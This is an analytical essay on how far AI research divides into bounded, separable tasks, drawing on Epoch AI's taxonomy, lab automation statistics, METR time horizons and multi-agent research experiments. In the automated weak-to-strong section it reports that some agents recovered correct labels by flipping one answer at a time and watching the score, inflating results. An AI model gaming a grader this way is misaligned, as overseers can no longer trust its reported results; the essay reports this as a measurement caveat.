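Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) takes its title from a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each. Economists use the database to study automation, but its tasks are too broad for tracking AI research. The first one listed for computer researchers is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up a list for AI R&D alone. From published research and brainstorming they collected over sixty tasks in six categories:

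| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, divides into monitoring runs, operating hardware and keeping the service reliable for users. Monitoring in turn includes watching runs in progress, catching problems and correcting faulty runs.

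In 2024, David Owen interviewed eight AI researchers for Epoch AI about how the tasks in their work differ and when machines might take them over. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows Owen in dividing the work into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It also has separate categories for decisions and communication.

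Denain, Kwon and Ho also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of the steering and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective. The ratings also measure current automation rather than boundedness, since a task can rise from 2 to 4 within a year without changing.

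### Bounded tasks and easily checked ones

Epoch AI did not sort its tasks into bounded and open-ended ones. The sorting below is new, and other people could reasonably disagree with parts of it. It covers twelve activities that Epoch AI or OpenAI mentions in describing the taxonomy. An activity counts as bounded if it meets three conditions:

- Someone can describe the output before the work starts.
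- A skilled person can roughly estimate how long the work will take.
- The work has a recognisable end other than a deadline or an exhausted budget.

The last condition is stricter than Drexler's, because he allows a budget or a deadline to end a task. Without this condition, almost every task would count as bounded, since a manager can set a deadline for any investigation. The final column of the table separately records whether a colleague could soon tell if the result was good.

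| Activity | Category | Bounded? | Easy to check soon afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to scale up a post-training recipe | Decide | Yes | No |
| Choose the next experiment | Decide | Yes | No |
| Come up with research ideas | Design | No | No |
| Write an engineering specification | Design | Yes | Partly |
| Write code for an experiment | Build | Yes | Mostly |
| Build a dataset | Build | Yes | Partly |
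| Monitor a training run | Run | Yes | Mostly |
| Keep a cluster of chips working | Run | No | Yes |
| Keep the service for users stable | Run | No | Yes |
| Analyse an experiment's results | Analyze | Yes | Partly |
| Keep up with outside research | Analyze | No | No |
| Write a memo on the findings | Communicate | Yes | Mostly |

Eight of the twelve activities are bounded, though some are close calls. Analysing results is bounded if the researcher has fixed the question, but a surprising result can start an investigation with no obvious end. Two of the four open-ended activities, those that concern chips and users, are ongoing duties that a laboratory could divide into shifts or separate incidents without losing much. The search for ideas is harder to divide, because a request for twenty ideas by Friday has an end but may not produce a good one.

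Whether a task is bounded doesn't determine how easy it is to check. Deciding whether to scale up a recipe may take one meeting, yet the team might not learn for weeks whether it decided well. Keeping a cluster working never ends, but anyone can look up how often it has failed. Training an agent by reinforcement learning requires a score, which a task doesn't provide just by having a clear end. Drexler could therefore be right that most tasks are bounded even if some of the bounded ones are among the hardest to automate.

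Researchers can sometimes turn a judgement into a task they can score. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This task is bounded and has a definite answer, but someone first has to supply the two ideas and run the tests.

The proportion of eight in twelve is not an estimate for the whole list, partly because the twelve tasks are not a random sample. The share also depends on how finely one divides the work. Splitting "write code for an experiment" into ten smaller coding tasks would raise the bounded share from 8 of 12 (67 percent) to 17 of 21 (81 percent). Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task whenever machines would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and they divided tasks that call for research "taste" especially finely because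 people disagree about them. Those choices are sensible for tracking automation, but they mean that the number of tasks of each kind reflects the list's purpose.

The list describes research as people do it today. It comes with the caveat that AI systems might make progress by quite different routes, and that agents with other ways of communicating may have no use for memos. A list of tasks also omits whatever workers learn between them, which is the core of Newman's argument that a project is more than its parts.

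### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

For its September 2026 report on research acceleration, OpenAI used Epoch AI's taxonomy to classify the output of its coding agents, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

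We would expect this if people still set the direction, and OpenAI writes that they do. But token counts are a poor measure of how much agents plan. A decision to abandon a network design can take one sentence, while a program that prepares data may run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of a laboratory's important decisions, planning could be a tiny share of what they wrote.

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as "researchers". By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent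 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Use is very uneven. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeeded by having an AI classifier judge the outcomes of researchers' sessions. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, which could be as minor as a reminder about a file name or as important as the insight that kept the task from failing.

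In OpenAI's November study, the question was how often agents finished delegated tasks with no human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied much more by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

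This gap does not match the difference between bounded and open-ended work. Serving code usually has a clear specification, and engineers can measure its correctness and speed. Agents still failed at it three times out of four, perhaps because a change has to fit into a large system that many people depend on. Success rates, including the 79 percent for monitoring, are therefore weak evidence of whether a task is bounded or open-ended.

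The rise from 23 to 46 percent may reflect both better agents and a change in the mix of delegated tasks. Suppose agents did only monitoring, at 79 percent success, and serving code, at 25 percent. If monitoring grew from 20 to 60 percent of their work, overall success would rise from 36 to 57 percent without any improvement in the agents. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, if researchers grew more confident and began to delegate harder tasks.

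### The selection problem

OpenAI's records of delegated work can't show what share of all research is bounded, because researchers choose what to delegate and have good reason to choose work that is already well defined. OpenAI also defines its "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

Two laboratories might each have 100 tasks a week. In the first, 70 tasks are bounded, and the researchers delegate 57 of those and 3 of the others to AI agents. In the second, 40 are bounded, and the researchers delegate 38 of those and 2 of the others. Bounded tasks make up 95 percent of the delegated work in both laboratories (57 of 60 and 38 of 40), so the share of bounded tasks in the agents' records does not show what share of a laboratory's total work is bounded.

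OpenAI's September method also excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes from its success rates. It is clear whether an agent fixed a crashed program, but an explanation of why a model reasons badly may be impossible to grade for months. So even when researchers delegate open-ended work, it is more likely to be excluded from the figures.

The remedy is to sample all the work, delegated or not. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) comes closer to this. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried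 out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on Epoch AI's scale.

By August, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D (level 4 on the scale), up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was fully autonomous. The index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI, so it avoids some of the problems of counting tasks.

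If work that Claude mostly completes from a single request is bounded, 26 percent is a rough minimum for the bounded share of working time. The true share could be far higher, because Claude may be unable to complete many bounded tasks this way. The measured share depends little on the nature of the research, which can't have changed enough in six months to explain the increase since February.

The figure of over 90 percent is more useful for testing Drexler's claim. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. So in nearly all the work Anthropic measured, people had found substantial parts they could separate and hand over. The figure does not measure whether the remaining decisions and assembly were bounded.

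Anthropic's sample has gaps too, because it contains only work that left a written record. A researcher who spends an afternoon wondering whether a whole approach is mistaken may leave none. Claude also rated its own contribution, though through a separate evaluator.

### How long a bounded task can be

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

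METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

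Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates imply that *b* is about 0.6 and that the model should succeed on roughly two thirds of four-hour tasks. A model with a long 50 percent horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

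*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR (2026) found faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days on its original tasks and 89 days on an expanded set. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon Anthropic reports as "at least" 16 hours.

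By then the models were becoming too capable for the test. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR expanded its task set, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and it relied on estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its curve-fitting that lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

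Better tests of the same kind would still not show what share of research is bounded, because METR's tasks are bounded by design. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a success criterion that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Its human testers also start with little background, like new employees. Someone who already knows a laboratory's code could finish a comparable job sooner, so an eight-hour horizon does not equal eight hours of that person's normal work. Chan and colleagues add that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect generating and choosing research ideas.

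The time horizon helps clarify what "limited duration" can mean. METR excludes long jobs that anyone could trivially split up, so it regards solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Such a task has a clear end, but its steps depend closely on one another.

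Bounded tasks can also be very long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an AI system that worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600, on one of the largest tasks in MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. The task had a definite goal, which is consistent with the wording of Drexler's claim, but such a long run fits less well with the picture of research as many short jobs whose results people can inspect along the way.

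### What AI researchers expect

People who do the research can describe work that doesn't appear in agents' records. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, how organisations would respond, and what risks might follow.

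Seventeen participants described a similar path. AI first speeds up programming, then becomes more autonomous, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages:

1. AI tools make researchers faster, but people still limit the pace because they have to oversee the work.
2. AI handles parts of a research project by itself while people keep the high-level direction.
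3. AI carries out complete research cycles.

The second stage is close to Drexler's account of the division of labour, and to what OpenAI and Anthropic reported a year later. In the third, people delegate a whole cycle to AI instead of a single task, including the choice of what to try. A cycle can still have an end, so this stage need not contradict the claim about boundedness. But the participants evidently regarded bounded assignments as a phase that better AI would end, whereas Drexler regards them as a lasting feature of research. One participant said that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means".

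Another participant, at a frontier company, thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. If so, the open-ended part of research is either small or more like coding than it seems. In a later experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but still wrote poor papers. That result counts against the participant's view, though the experiment had only two main runs.

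The participants agreed about the first three stages but not about what would follow. Researchers at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier companies, and participants disagreed about when it might happen. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The study shows the range of opinion well but is a poor guide to how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 14 percent took part, and they recruited many through papers and workshops on closely related subjects. The interviews also took place before the agents of 2026. The study did not try to find what share of the participants' own work was bounded, which a time diary would have shown better than an interview about the future.

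### "Most" by number, by time and by contribution

Most AI R&D tasks are probably bounded, if each task counts equally. Eight of the twelve activities in the small sample above met a fairly strict definition, and a laboratory could turn two of the other four into a series of bounded jobs with little effort. A more generous definition, which also counted a deadline or a spent budget as an ending, would include nearly everything. Drexler's claim is best supported, but least informative, as a claim about the number of tasks. Several people could independently sort Epoch AI's full list or Anthropic's 378 detailed categories and see how often they agreed, which would at least show whether the distinction is clear enough to use for counting.

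The claim is plausible but less secure when measured by working time. Anthropic's index suggests that bounded tasks take up at least about a quarter of that time, and people had handed large parts of almost all the other work to AI. Anthropic's estimate that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work also supports the claim. But setting direction is only one kind of open-ended work. A researcher may spend three weeks on a strange dip in a training curve without knowing whether it matters, and a record of working hours would probably list that time under debugging or analysis.

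Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, and OpenAI's November study also examines this. Finding out how much of the work is bounded would also require asking researchers, when they start a piece of work, whether they know what would count as finishing it. Asking afterwards would be less reliable, because a successful investigation looks much more orderly once the answer is known. The survey would also need repeating, since agents keep taking over bounded work from researchers.

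There is no good estimate of how much of the progress in AI research comes from bounded tasks. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November study credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pre-training. They also complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop", and one had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. So agents have begun to contribute to the part of research that looked most open-ended. It is unclear whether they did so in sessions with a set question and a budget, which would support Drexler's view, or in long exchanges that a researcher kept redirecting.

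OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Since agents mostly receive well-defined work, this suggests that such work contributes a good deal. But respondents were guessing about a hypothetical trade, and they may have overlooked work their colleagues do that nobody has written down.

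Outsiders currently have little chance of settling how much of AI research consists of bounded tasks. In July, METR (2026) noted that the size of AI's contributions is hard to compare with that of human effort, and that reports favour successes. OpenAI's index of its models' capabilities records the combined result of people, agents and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), much of the assessment's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers.

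A laboratory could get a better estimate by tracing a finished model's improvements back to the work that produced them, including failed attempts, and recording which of that work had a defined endpoint from the start. It could also keep agents off open-ended work on some projects but not others and compare the results. Findings from either method would reveal which ideas worked and how the laboratory found them, the kind of information that Anthropic removed.

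## What happens when research is split among many AI agents

Researchers can test loose coupling more directly than boundedness by giving the same job to one AI agent and to several, then comparing the results. If the parts of the job are loosely coupled, the team should do about as well as the single agent for the same total cost, and finish sooner. If they are tightly coupled, the agents will repeat each other's work, undo each other's changes or produce pieces that don't fit together.

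The result also depends on whether the experimenter fixes the budget or the deadline. Suppose ten agents waste half their effort. On the same budget as one efficient agent, they do half as much useful work. With the same deadline but ten times the budget, they do five times as much, which may suit a laboratory that needs results quickly.

Ought, a non-profit research group, tried something similar with people in the late 2010s. In its trials of "factored cognition", each participant worked for a short time on one small part of a question and knew little about the rest. In a related trial, programmers took ten-minute turns at a mathematical problem and left notes for the next person. These trials didn't settle how far the method could go, partly because it is hard to separate the effect of dividing a problem from differences between the participants. With AI, an experimenter can give every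 part to a copy of the same agent.

### Divisible and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every team had the same total budget as the single agent. In a centralised team, one agent handed out the work and checked the results. In an independent team, the agents never communicated, and their answers were simply joined together. The average success rates were:

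| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The financial questions divided well because one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned these three steps to different agents and used much of its budget on messages.

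This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues arrived at it by reading the agents' logs after the experiments. Their task-complexity score was almost the same for financial analysis (0.41) as for Minecraft (0.42), so it could not have predicted which would be easier to split among agents. None of the six sets of tasks is AI research. The closest is probably software repair, where teams did slightly worse than single agents, but each configuration attempted only 20 repairs. Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, so the software result may have little to do with coupling.

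### Sixteen agents and a compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes a larger project from February 2026. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. No agent was in charge. Each claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name, so that the others would choose something else.

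At first the work divided easily, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent fixed the same bug and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents did no better than one.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, so agents could work on different bugs in different files. The kernel had looked like a single task mainly because a failure didn't show which file had caused it. The files were still not fully independent, since some pairs worked separately but failed together. Late in the project, new features also often broke old ones, even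 after Carlini had added stricter automatic tests.

AI researchers rarely have anything like GCC, because nobody has a correct version of the model they are trying to build. They can do something similar by adding new components one at a time to last year's working recipe, but this will miss components that only help together. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) highlights a related point from a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

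### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the research problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

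The agents worked separately but shared findings and code. The team improved faster and ended with better results when each agent started with a different broad direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few popular approaches. But more detailed planning made the results worse. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, many were useless, and agents committed to them could not change course after early bad results.

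The main weakness of this divided research was that its results did not reliably hold outside the experiment. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, so the 0.97 result is probably too high. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

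Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, repeated the approach on ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each problem, and each agent began every new attempt in a fresh session with a file of notes. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's results and 17.1 percent when they could not, though each setup was run only once.

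Here, giving five agents five different directions from human researchers did not help, which conflicts with the earlier result. This is possibly because all five had read the same survey of existing research and could see a ranking of every method so far. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, but scores kept rising. Convergence may therefore be harmless when the popular approach is good, but a team can't know that in advance.

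### What parallel agents need from one another

*AIRA_2* (2026) tested up to eight agents on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build accurate machine-learning models. Each agent had its own chip. A coordinating program stored the agents' solutions and gave each idle agent one to improve or two to combine. The table gives the average percentile that the final solutions, after 72 hours, would have reached among human competitors.

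| Set-up | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Eight agents sharing solutions | 76.0 |
| Eight agents starting from scratch each time | 65.2 |
| One agent | 63.5 |
| Eight agents that share solutions but score their own work | 56.3 |

Without sharing, eight agents improved faster than one but ended up hardly any better. Poor scoring did even more damage. In the first three set-ups, a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data. When agents scored their own solutions, lucky results and faulty tests misled the search, and eight agents appeared to do worse than one, though the margins of error are fairly wide.

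A formula in *AIRA_2* describes how the percentile *P* depends on the number of agents *N* and the hours *t*, with logarithms to base 10:

*P* = 100*g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.63*t* + 1) × log(4.85*N* + 1)

After 72 hours, it gives about the 63rd percentile for one agent, the 70th for two, the 74th for four and the 78th for eight, so the later doublings add less than the first. This is partly because a percentile cannot exceed 100.

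Sharing does not prevent duplication if agents choose their own tasks. In a programming experiment from *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), an advisor agent proposed three different tasks, but the experimenters withheld them from the three workers. All three workers then wrote code to decode the same kind of symbol, and none improved the score. Two later submitted files identical except for one label. Copies of one model tend to pick the same task first, so Carlini's agents needed a way to claim tasks.

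Assigned roles help with this. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents wrote kernels for AI chips. Kernels from agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those from independent agents, and in 1.3 to 33.9 percent less time than those from agents that shared their experience but had no specialised roles.

Agents can also remember too much. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four separate agents on four tasks, using the same total budget for each setup. The four agents did 10 to 21 percent better on three tasks but no better on the fourth, improving the training of a small language model. Agents with long histories made smaller and smaller changes until progress almost stopped. Tan and colleagues then let four agents read each other's solutions and periodically discarded everything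 except the best solution. This team did best on all four tasks.

In these tasks, the best program already contains most of what worked, and the record of failed attempts mainly made the agents cautious. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Newman's view that losing the small lessons workers have learned harms a project. If a project's main lesson is that an idea is wrong, the best program so far may not record that lesson.

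*AutoScientists* (2026) had better results on the same kind of model training. Its agents organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the network's architecture, the training schedule and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network as it learns). They needed 34 experiments to reach the level a single agent reached after 65. In another comparison, they found seven improvements while the single agent found none in 100 experiments, although one of the seven only corrected for noise in the starting score. The experiments used different systems, but dividing the search by subject probably helped.

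Agents can sometimes combine finished models as well as ideas. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on post-training and copied trained models from one another 57 times. The best model trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and the team reached 65.5 by averaging the weights of models from different agents. After hour 21, every new best model combined the work of several agents.

### Whether separate improvements add up

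In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, attracted attention with autoresearch, in which one agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Fortune (2026) lists the three parts of what an analyst called "the Karpathy Loop": one file to change, one measurable goal and a fixed time limit for each experiment. These limits make the task very clearly bounded.

According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), an AI agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. The gains added up and carried over to a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. If all 20 contributed equally, each cut training time by about 0.6 percent. But the agent tested each change on top of those it had already kept. If twenty agents had each found one improvement to the original code,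 several of those improvements might have solved the same problem.

A public competition to train a copy of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time has a similar limitation. By May 2025, 21 successive records had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, and by March 2026 the total speedup was 31-fold. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. These factors multiply by definition, because each new record starts from earlier code. The competition is good evidence that many people can improve one system in turn, but not that they could have made all the improvements at once.

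In a benchmark built on these records, an agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the next, with or without hints. In 2025, agents often failed even with detailed hints. They failed because many of the steps were too hard for them, not because the work was divided, since every step had a clear starting point and score. Today's agents are far more capable.

A better test is to try the improvements both separately and together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Gundlach et al., 2026) did this with five changes to small language models. The large gains mostly combined, and the best model tested had all five changes. But some changes affected each other's benefit by about 0.024 nats (a unit of prediction error), which is enough to cancel a refinement worth 0.02 nats on its own. A laboratory can therefore develop a few large improvements separately with some confidence,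 but it has to test many small ones together.

The parts of an agent can combine less well than the parts of a model. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) added components to the software around a small language model that answered questions. The agent scored 0.233 on average with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components.

### An agent that rewrites research agents

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided the work between an inner and an outer agent. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to meet a target, within a fixed budget. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including how it chooses what to try next and what it remembers. Both agents' language models stay the same. The system grades each new version on data that the inner agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if it beats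 the best version so far.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Each rewrite was a bounded task with a clear test. But the outer agent always started from the best version so far, so the experiment does not show that 99 agents working in parallel could have made the same progress in a few hours. The hidden grades were also essential, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had scored higher than the current best on the data the inner agent could see.

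"Recursive" needs some qualification, because people built the outer agent used throughout the main run. In a separate test, the researchers gave the outer agent's job to one of the improved agents. Over three runs of 50 steps, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent, which Srikanth and colleagues call inconclusive. So an agent can improve research agents, but there is no evidence yet that the improved agents are better at making further improvements.

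Random variation was a problem at both levels. If a bad rewrite gets a high grade by chance, everything that follows builds on it.

### Ten tasks with a 46 percent chance of success

A simple calculation shows how much it matters to catch errors early. Suppose a project has ten tasks, and an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing each one, which is OpenAI's October estimate for tasks of two to four hours. Assume that all attempts, including retries, are independent of one another.

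If errors go unnoticed until the end, the project succeeds only when all ten tasks do. The chance of that is 0.46^10, or about 0.04 percent. The laboratory would have to run the whole project about 2,360 times on average, which means 23,600 attempts at individual tasks. If it can check each result and retry failures immediately, each task takes an average of 2.2 attempts (1/0.46), and the whole project takes about 22.

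Shortening the tasks helps much less than checking them. Suppose the laboratory splits each task into two halves, each with a 68 percent chance of success (0.68 × 0.68 is about 0.46). Without checks, the project still succeeds only 0.04 percent of the time. With a check after each half, it takes about 29 half-length attempts, equivalent to 15 full ones. Checking reduces the work about a thousandfold, and halving the tasks then saves roughly a third of what remains.

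But the checks have to be good. If they miss one failure in ten, about 89 percent of accepted results are correct, and the chance that all ten results are correct falls to 33 percent.

The independence assumption also makes retrying look more effective than it often is. If an agent always completes 46 percent of tasks and never completes the rest, retrying doesn't help, and neither does running more copies of the same agent. For the remaining tasks, a laboratory would need a different model, a different approach or a person.

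Drexler's claim is about the scope and duration of tasks, but when research is split among many agents, these matter less than whether someone can check each result before the next task depends on it. A two-day task with a reliable test is a better unit of work than a two-hour task that nobody can check until the project ends.

### Which research has proved separable

The clearest successes are searches for better training code, kernels and settings, where an automatic test scores each attempt within minutes or hours. Small teams of agents can divide this work if they share results and avoid choosing the same tasks. Physical experiments can also run in parallel. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controlled its own robot and copied successful methods from the others, and adding more agent-robot pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable way to do a task.

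Software engineering can be divided among agents when tests show where a fault lies, but this gets harder the more the parts have to work together. Similarly, in post-training, agents can study deception and sycophancy separately, but fixing one fault in a model can make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together when it corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, close to the 72 percent closed by the version Anthropic released.

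Nobody has shown that agents can separately develop the parts of a frontier model and combine them at full scale without much further work. The failed transfer to Anthropic's production systems suggests that combining them is difficult. These experiments also didn't test whether agents can choose what to research, because people supplied the problem and the measure of success in all of them. The evidence therefore supports loose coupling for a large class of measurable research, but not for AI research as a whole.

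### Trammell's proposed experiment

These experiments mostly used between three and sixteen agents, while an automated laboratory might run thousands or millions. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period.

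The history of Moore's law mixes the difficulty of coordinating more researchers with the growing difficulty of the problems. Keeping the problem and the period fixed separates the two. If 100 agents and 1,000 agents start from the same code and have the same two days, they face the same problems, so any difference in their results comes from how well they work together. Trammell wants to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or make coordination harder. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moves. This matters for his growth model because progress in it depends on how fast such tools improve.

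Some limits would remain however many agents there were. If each experiment takes five minutes and depends on the result of the previous one, there is time for at most 576 in a row in two days. A thousand agents could run a thousand such sequences in parallel, but each sequence would still be limited to 576 experiments.

The experimenters would also have to account for luck. Suppose every agent finds an equally good method, and random error in the scores has a standard deviation of one point. The best score will be about 1.5 points too high among ten agents and 3.2 points too high among 1,000, so the larger population would appear to do better without having found a better method. Retesting each population's best method several times would remove most of this error.

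Trammell warns that copies of one model share the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If 1,000 copies of Claude do little better than 100, the cause could be the problem itself or the copies' similarity. Repeating the experiment with a mixture of models from different developers would help show which.

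## Whether AI-driven research raises machine intelligence at an increasing rate

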